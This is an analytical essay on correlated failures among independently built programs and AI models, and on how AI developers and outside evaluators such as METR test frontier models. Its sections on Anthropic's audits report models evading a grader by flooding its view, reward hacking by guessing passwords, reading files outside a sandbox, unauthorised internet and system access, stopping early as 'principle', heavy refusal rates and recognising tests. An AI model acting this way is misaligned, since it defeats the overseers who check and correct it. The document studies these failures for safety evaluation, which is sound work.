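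Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so students who had never met were making the same errors. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Experience didn't prevent shared mistakes, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

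### The argument over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing. Avizienis argued that with a stricter method, the programmers would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. His group had run its own experiment with six programs and found few identical faults.

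Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a better record than any the UCLA group had published. The UCLA researchers had also counted identical faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

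The reply is convincing on this narrow point, but the experiment doesn't show that separate versions are useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it did. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that, despite this average improvement, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

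The reply also mentions a study by Shimeall and Leveson, who found that even extensive testing of eight program versions was unlikely to reveal the faults that made the versions fail together. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because the people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as programmers.

### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical explanation. Some cases are harder than others. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on case x. The average of t over all cases is E[t], and its variance, Var(t), measures how much the difficulty varies. If two people write their versions separately, then

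chance that both fail = E[t]² + Var(t)

The first term is how often the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance term can't be negative, so on average they fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose t is 0.01 on 90% of cases and 0.3 on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.039² = 0.0015. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.0091, about six times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard 10%.

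In this model, the two versions fail independently on any given case, but their failures are correlated when nobody knows in advance how hard the case is. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, seeing one version fail suggests that the case is hard, which makes it more likely that the other version failed too.

Copies of one AI model could do even worse. Suppose a model always fails on 3.9% of cases and never on the rest. A second copy would fail on exactly the same cases, so both copies would fail together on 3.9% of cases and the second would add nothing.

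Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people produce by different methods. Each method now has its own hard cases. If a(x) and b(x) are the two failure chances on case x, then

chance that both fail = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then both fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose two versions each have hard cases making up 10% of the total, with no overlap. Each version fails with a chance of 0.3 on its own hard cases and 0.01 on all others. The joint failure rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0007, less than half of what independence predicts.

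| How many of its hard cases the second version shares with the first | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0091 |
| Half | 0.0049 |
| One in ten | 0.0015 |
| None | 0.0007 |

Sharing one hard case in ten gives exactly the independent rate, because two randomly chosen sets, each containing 10% of cases, would overlap by that much. Two versions therefore reach independence only if their hard cases overlap no more than they would by chance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming anything better than independence in a real project.

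### From failing together to missing a fault

The same formula applies to a builder and a tester. Let a(x) be the chance that the builder gets case x wrong, and b(x) the chance that the tester would miss a fault there. A fault goes undetected when both happen.

Suppose a coding agent meets 1,000 situations, and the hard ones are those where the user has hinted at permission without giving it. With the numbers above, the agent does something wrong in 39 of the 1,000. Suppose also that the tester would miss a fault in 3.9% of situations on average. If the tester also struggles with hinted permission, it misses about nine of the 39 faults, almost a quarter, rather than the one or two that its average miss rate would suggest. If its hard cases don't overlap with the agent's at all, it misses fewer than one.

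A tester's average record can therefore be very misleading about how well it finds a particular builder's faults. A tester from the builder's model family could find 96% of faults planted at random and still miss a quarter of the builder's own.

### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

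On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 1986, the ratio was about ten.

Geometry again caused much of the trouble. For one condition, the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can often contain them. The difference is large when the points form a long, flat triangle, so these programs wrongly rejected points that fit.

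Using a different tool, which usually meant a different company's model, helped only a little. Ron and colleagues found that, among programs that failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. But none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed at all. For the circle problem, then, whether the second model got the geometry right mattered more than whether it came from another company.

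When three programs voted, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. One very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and any two good programs would outvote it, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. Voting can't remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs make it. The experiment also covers only one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have seen discussions of it in training.

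Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers calculated how much more reliable three voting programs would be than one if they failed independently, and then how much of that gain the real programs achieved. Programs from different models achieved 44% of it, while programs from one model achieved 27%. With five programs, the figures were 44% and 24%.

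So a mixture of models was clearly better than copies of one model, but it achieved less than half the improvement expected if the models' failures were independent. The researchers also told the models to reason step by step or to look for an unconventional solution, but neither instruction made much difference to which tests the programs failed. If a developer tells a fresh copy of the builder to think like an outsider, it will probably still make many of the builder's mistakes.

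Programs were even more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. These are among the cases a tester most needs to get right. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without examining how the grid's contents were arranged.

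### Judges that prefer models like themselves

A judge model can mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are.

Raw agreement is a poor measure because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. CAPA subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. If they are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions. Both will be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they will happen to pick the same wrong option, which adds 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions,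 then

CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated ones would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike. The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more like itself. Some of the difference was deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

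In one example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama did better, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen.

This extends self-preference from a judge's own answers to those of any model that makes similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and can't show that similarity causes the higher marks. To show causation, they would have to make a model less similar without changing its ability, which nobody knows how to do.

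### How much the developer matters

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. They also estimated how features of a pair of models affected this agreement.

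| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing among the wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models came from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they had the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Increase if both were well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

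Models agreed more when they shared a company or architecture, as expected, but most of the agreement remained when they shared neither. On HELM, the accuracy of the two models mattered several times more than whether the same company had made both. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

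Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because question writers include tempting wrong answers on purpose in multiple-choice tests, and people would often fall for the same ones. Also, if the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

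### Are the strongest models becoming more alike?

If strong models make the same mistakes whoever builds them, then using a tester from another company will help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets, including one in which models rated job applicants.

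The programming evidence suggests the opposite. Nogueira and colleagues found that strong models' programs failed in more distinctive ways than weak models' programs. On their scale, 0 means two programs fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent, and higher scores mean they fail together more often. GPT-OSS paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while the most similar pairs of weak models scored about 2.40. Many weak models made the same simple errors that the strongest models avoided, such as choosing a method that was too slow for large inputs.

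These results may not conflict. A program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question. Nogueira and colleagues also left out any program that failed three basic tests, and they didn't include the largest models of the time. So it isn't clear which pattern would hold for a safety test, where a judge reads a long record of an agent's work and decides whether the agent behaved acceptably. A developer would have to measure this for the models it uses.

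Models from different companies may also be related, because developers sometimes train a model on another model's output, which is called distillation. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers so that distillation within a company wouldn't affect the trend, but this doesn't exclude models trained on a rival model's output.

A judge can also label the training data for a model that it later judges, and its mistakes could pass to that model. Another experiment by Goel and colleagues gives an idea of how this could happen. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The small model got some questions wrong that the large model could answer after training on correct labels. When the large model trained on the small model's labels instead, it answered 71.9% of those questions correctly.

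So the large model resisted many of its teacher's mistakes, but it was wrong on 28.1% of questions that it could have learned to answer. If the small model that taught it later judged those answers, it would probably approve many of them. This matters for a developer that uses one model both to label training data and to grade the trained model, even if the two models are from different families.

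### Do another family's tests find more faults?

Most of this evidence concerns models that answer questions or write programs, and there is much less on whether a model from another family writes better tests. A good experiment would have several models each test programs from every family, including their own, to separate the effect of a tester's general skill from that of its relationship to the builder. Sion and April's comparison could not separate these effects because it had only one builder and one outside tester.

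*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests built mainly from AI-written programs miss a far larger share of the bugs in human code than in AI code. The AI models' errors formed tight clusters, while human errors were spread out. This suggests that a model may be good at anticipating other models' typical mistakes, which is a point in favour of a related tester. However, the paper compares AI models with people, so it doesn't show whether one model family is better than another at finding a given builder's bugs.

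A tester's ability matters as well as its background. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that models that were better at solving programming problems generally also wrote better tests. But even capable testers miss many faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* deliberately used faults that were hard to find, and models given inputs known to trigger them still wrote tests that detected at most about 30% of them.

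### When the outsider is weaker

The earlier example shows roughly how much skill a developer could give up by choosing an outside tester and still catch more faults. The related tester let about nine of the agent's 39 faults escape. Suppose an outside tester is less skilled overall but misses faults at the same rate in every situation, hard or easy. It would let fewer faults escape than the related tester as long as it missed less than 23% of them, even though the related tester would miss only 3.9% across all situations. If the outside tester missed 30%, about 12 faults would escape, and the related tester would be the better choice.

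This is the most favourable case for a weaker outsider, because real outsiders find some of the same situations hard. The more these hard situations overlap, the less ability the developer can give up in choosing an outsider. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about people: a very different second method can still fail often enough on the first method's hard cases to make the pair worse. They add that developers seldom know enough about two methods to tell which choice is better.

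Still, a weaker outside tester might have some knowledge that a stronger target lacks. In Goel and colleagues' training experiment, the large models got some questions wrong even after training on correct labels, while the small models got them right. After training on the small models' labels, the large models answered 42.2% of these questions correctly, so the small models evidently had some knowledge that the large ones didn't.

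Testing a new model with an earlier one from the same family, as in the third arrangement, risks both problems. The older model is usually less able than its successor and may share many of its blind spots. If it marks correct answers wrong when its own answer is mistaken, as Kim and colleagues' weaker judges did, it will also raise false alarms.

An outside tester may lack information rather than ability. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided not to have separate teams write different versions of the software for its 777 airliner. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. It used different types of processor instead. An AI developer that brings in another company's model and tells it little about the project could lose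 a similar defence.

A developer can use both the related tester and an outsider. A fault then escapes only when both miss it, so the pair detects at least as many faults as the related tester alone. The outsider may add little if the same faults are hard for both to detect, but even a weak model can catch something that a strong one missed.

The developer also has to decide what to do when the judges disagree. Suppose three judges find the same 10% of situations hard, and each has a 30% chance of missing a fault there and a 1% chance elsewhere. One judge alone misses faults in about 39 situations per 1,000, and a majority vote misses them in about 22. If one objection is enough to send the record to a person, a fault gets through only when all three judges miss it, which happens in fewer than three situations per 1,000. But a person then has to read every false alarm that any judge raises.

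## How AI developers and outside evaluators test new models today

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, with two testing models, but both were Claude models. For most of the seven jobs in a safety test, the Opus 4.8 system card gives enough detail to work out who did them.

### Who did what for Claude Opus 4.8

The alignment assessment looked for hidden goals, deception, recklessness and similar problems. Its main test was an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model put Opus 4.8 in an invented situation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scored the result. Each investigator model worked through Anthropic's list of about 1,300 scenarios, most of them handwritten, for a total of about 2,600 sessions.

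One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The other was a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. Helpful-only versions lack the usual safeguards, so Anthropic expected this one to be good at playing users who want help with something harmful.

The investigator starts from a scenario description, such as an instruction to find out whether the target deletes files without permission. It then writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their output. It can also write some of the target's earlier replies, or rewind and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions, the target works on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. The judge then scores the target on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as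 flattery, fraud and reckless use of tools.

| Job | Who did it for the Opus 4.8 audit |
|---|---|
| Naming the hazards | Anthropic |
| Choosing the scenarios | People wrote most of the list, and the investigators filled in the details |
| Building the test software | Anthropic |
| Running the tests | Mythos Preview and the helpful-only Opus 4.7 |
| Scoring | The same two models, with staff reading a sample |
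| Interpreting | Anthropic's researchers |
| Reporting | Anthropic's staff, after Mythos Preview had reviewed a draft |

People therefore decided most of what the audit looked for, while Claude models determined how each scenario played out and scored it. One small exception was a set of 23 scenarios that Anthropic based on real work sessions. An automated screen picked sessions that gave the model a good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work, so these scenarios would have left out any kind of opportunity the screen did not detect.

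Anthropic also examined how Opus 4.8 had behaved during training. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training records and rated how surprising or worrying each one was. Several researchers then read summaries and some of the records behind them. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. No team could read all the records, so without Opus 4.7 the researchers would have had to use a much smaller sample. But a researcher who starts from a summary can easily miss what it leaves out.

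Opus 4.8 also evaded an AI grader during internal use at Anthropic. The grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the session and sent the model back to work if it found evidence of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script and concluded that the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large amount of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic's monitoring caught this, and Anthropic describes such cases as very rare. They are still a good reason not to let a model control what its grader reads.

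Staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves, and the whole assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time. Even 200 hours spent entirely on reading would allow only 12 minutes for each of 1,000 transcripts.

### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Before publishing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels. It asked the model to compare the draft with what staff were saying and to point out misrepresentations or important omissions. Anthropic also asked the model for a short opinion that the company could publish.

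Mythos Preview found no false statements but suggested three improvements:

- The draft concluded that speculating about graders hadn't affected what Opus 4.8 did. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training.
- Staff had often discussed the model's habit of stopping early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Mythos Preview thought the draft should connect the evidence about this from two separate sections.
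- One claim about behaviour late in training needed a further check to confirm that it applied to the released version.

Anthropic broadly agreed and said that better measurements of training-gaming would be ideal. The first suggestion was the most useful because it identified a missing test. A model closely related to the one being tested can evidently help choose the tests, even if people make the final choice.

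If Anthropic had not warned Mythos Preview to avoid its earlier review, the model would largely have repeated it, and readers might have taken the repetition as new confirmation.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for its August 2026 risk report, which covers all its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had access to Slack, internal documents and the company's code, and completed its review in 24 minutes. It began by acknowledging that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

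Mythos 5's criticisms were sharper this time. It found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which matters because a model may do well on a test it has already seen. Lastly, it objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it considered among the most informative about alignment, when the company could have published a less specific version. Anthropic published the report anyway, calling the criticisms fair and saying that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

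Mythos 5 also reviewed the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 objected that Anthropic's list of the audit's known blind spots left out some that staff had identified, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could measure behaviour that rare.

These reviews were more than flattery, since they included a complaint about Anthropic's redactions that the company is unlikely to have invented. But in all three, a Claude model called Anthropic's work "candid". The praise may be deserved, or Claude models may tend to write this in such reviews. A reviewer from another model family, with the same access, would help show which explanation is right.

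In May and September, Anthropic asked whether the draft matched its staff's internal discussions. A reviewer comparing the two can find a worry on Slack that the draft leaves out, but could miss a hazard that everyone at Anthropic has overlooked, because neither would mention it. Anthropic also writes the instructions for these reviews and decides what to do about the criticisms.

### Agreement between two Claude models

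Anthropic reports that its two investigator models generally agreed. Models from the same family can share mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence that the audit is consistent than that it is correct.

Anthropic's standard for agreement was also fairly loose. Agreement meant only that the two investigators never produced opposing statistically significant results, one in favour of a model and the other against it. One investigator could still have found a clear difference where the other found none.

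The two investigator models differed in ability and safeguards, so a result that held for both probably didn't depend on one model's quirks or its tendency to refuse criminal roles. Human readers could correct bad scores, but only in the transcripts they read.

A shared bias also does less harm when the scores are used to compare models. Anthropic says in its September card that the audit's scores are useful mainly for comparison. A judge that is equally lenient to every model will still rank them correctly, but the ranking becomes unreliable if the newest model makes more of the mistakes that the judge overlooks.

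The target model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various sessions were to be artificial. It easily separated fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that began with real work on an isolated computer. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.8 recognised the simulations by subtle features of AI-written text. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish tests from real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. An investigator model from another company might leave similar clues, so changing the model family may not solve this problem.

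Models' awareness of being tested seems to be a growing problem. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it had noticed a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge linked such signs to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

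### How the audit has changed

| | Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | About 1,300 | About 2,100 |
| Sessions | About 2,600 | About 4,100 |
| Investigators | Mythos Preview and a helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 and a helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Judge | The same two models | Mythos 5 |
| Reviewer of the draft | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |

The September audit covered more situations but used a narrower range of testers. Both investigators were versions of one model, which also judged the sessions and reviewed the draft. Anthropic listed blind spots including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that the model being tested can't complete without breaking out of its isolated computer.

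The September card also describes older models failing as testers. Anthropic checks its training tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating. It had checked some computer-use tasks with older, less capable models, which couldn't find certain tricks, and it hadn't rechecked older tasks after improving its methods. Mythos 5.1 was then trained on tasks that began at a login screen but gave it no password, and it was rewarded for guessing common ones such as "admin123".

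People reading the training records noticed this. In a full audit, Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use training environments either encouraged cheating or left room for it, and withdrew them from future training runs until it could improve them. The episode is a real example of the weakness in the third arrangement, where an earlier model tests its successor. The older model's lack of ability was enough to cause the failure, whether or not it shared blind spots with the newer one. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these tricks when given more computing time and better instructions.

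### Problems that came to light through outsiders

Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, had caught some recent incidents. In one, a partner was testing Claude Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.1 was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner searched its older records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same.

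Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model didn't hide what it was doing or change anything outside the test. But an evaluator with different tasks had found behaviour that thousands of sessions with Claude investigators had not revealed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute published its own report of the incident on 4 August.

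Outsiders can also help by asking for records. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. The agents missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered the set in August while assembling files for METR.

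Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It identified the same four incidents and found no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, although it still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by Claude.

Outside evaluators make mistakes too. One evaluation partner built the tests behind all four incidents. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

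In another search, the result depended on what Claude flagged. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 went through the human side of these conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts helps people find false alarms, but they would also need to read some unflagged ones to find out what Sonnet 5 had missed.

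### Testing across companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more of them but made more errors.

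This exercise separated tester from builder more thoroughly than a second Claude investigator does. Each company chose its own tests, used its own staff and had a commercial reason to notice a rival's faults. But a rival isn't neutral, and each company needed the other's cooperation. The models they tested are also several generations old.

Anthropic has released tools that work much like its internal audit. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes scenarios in ordinary language, and an investigator model and a judge model carry them out. Bloom, released that December, needs only a description of one behaviour, such as flattery, and a model then invents the scenarios as well. In the Opus 4.8 audit, people mostly chose the scenarios.

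Some outside testers use these tools. The UK AI Security Institute built on Petri to test whether Claude models would sabotage safety research while working as coding agents, and added its own software to make the setting more realistic. IEEE's guidance would allow checkers to share a tool with the developer if they tested it first. But if Petri's simulated users sound artificial, the model may recognise that it is being tested in both the developer's test and the institute's.

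OpenAI also uses outside evaluators. In 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard confidentiality agreement and concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes. The uncertainty range for that task length was wide, from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

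The broadest comparison so far also includes Google and Meta. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that develop them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts, METR also reviewed non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents.

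### How independent the outside evaluators are

Technical independence requires enough information for an evaluator to form its own view, and METR's work varies a lot in this respect. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) also had 10 business days and used five tasks. It looked at how much the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

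In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August report for METR using only the report itself (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Reviewers with only a report can find a bad argument but can't verify the facts behind it. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It referred readers to its separate assessment of AI research at the company, which drew on much more internal information. Even in that assessment, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

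Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking filters on. When a filter flags a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead. The security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in files and web pages could hijack Fable 5.1 while it was programming. In one set of tests, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests that received a valid answer.

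None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The headline rate of 9.26% is therefore useful for judging the combination of models that customers would get, but not very useful for judging Fable 5.1 alone. A tester who wants to study the new model needs the developer's permission to switch the filters off.

Managerial independence includes deciding what to publish, and Anthropic's terms on this have improved. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to that of employees. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment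 risks.

| METR's work | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, autumn 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final version |
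| Review of the August risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | Anthropic can't veto publication and can redact only narrow categories, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

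A company with the right to edit an evaluation may not have softened its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. In a published review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought the report didn't adequately support the conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Still, readers can't see which criticisms an evaluator left out because it expected the company to object.

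The developer also decides how to act on the findings. A few days after METR published its estimate that AI had roughly doubled, and possibly tripled, the pace of Anthropic's research, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for dangerous automation of research. METR had no power to change that decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's decisions on biological weapons and, more tentatively, on misalignment, but rejected the one on research automation.

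Financial independence is harder to judge. METR did its work on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 under unpaid agreements, so it had no fee to lose. Anthropic has set out conditions that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR can't do this work without access to the models, and an AI company could threaten to withdraw that access much as a client might threaten to stop paying.

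SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

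The last point is the most serious. The embedded team's terms come close to IEEE's integrated form, but IEEE assumes that the developers can't simply end the arrangement. The criticism about social ties is fair, but those ties didn't stop METR from rejecting Anthropic's argument in its review of the February report.

The UK AI Security Institute is more financially independent of AI developers because the British government funds it. But like METR, it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, which reduces the company's dependence on one group of people who know one another.

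### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor California requires an outside evaluation of every new frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out the details. Developers who sign it agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

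California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach, takes effect in January 2027.

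Illinois goes further with its yearly audits by financially independent auditors, but these don't start until 2028. Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Next Web noted in August that the trust hadn't yet done so.

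These rules apply to the people and organisations that carry out evaluations. They don't limit how closely a testing AI may be related to the model it tests, so an independent auditor could use a Claude model to investigate and score another Claude model.

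## The arguments for and against letting the builder choose the tests

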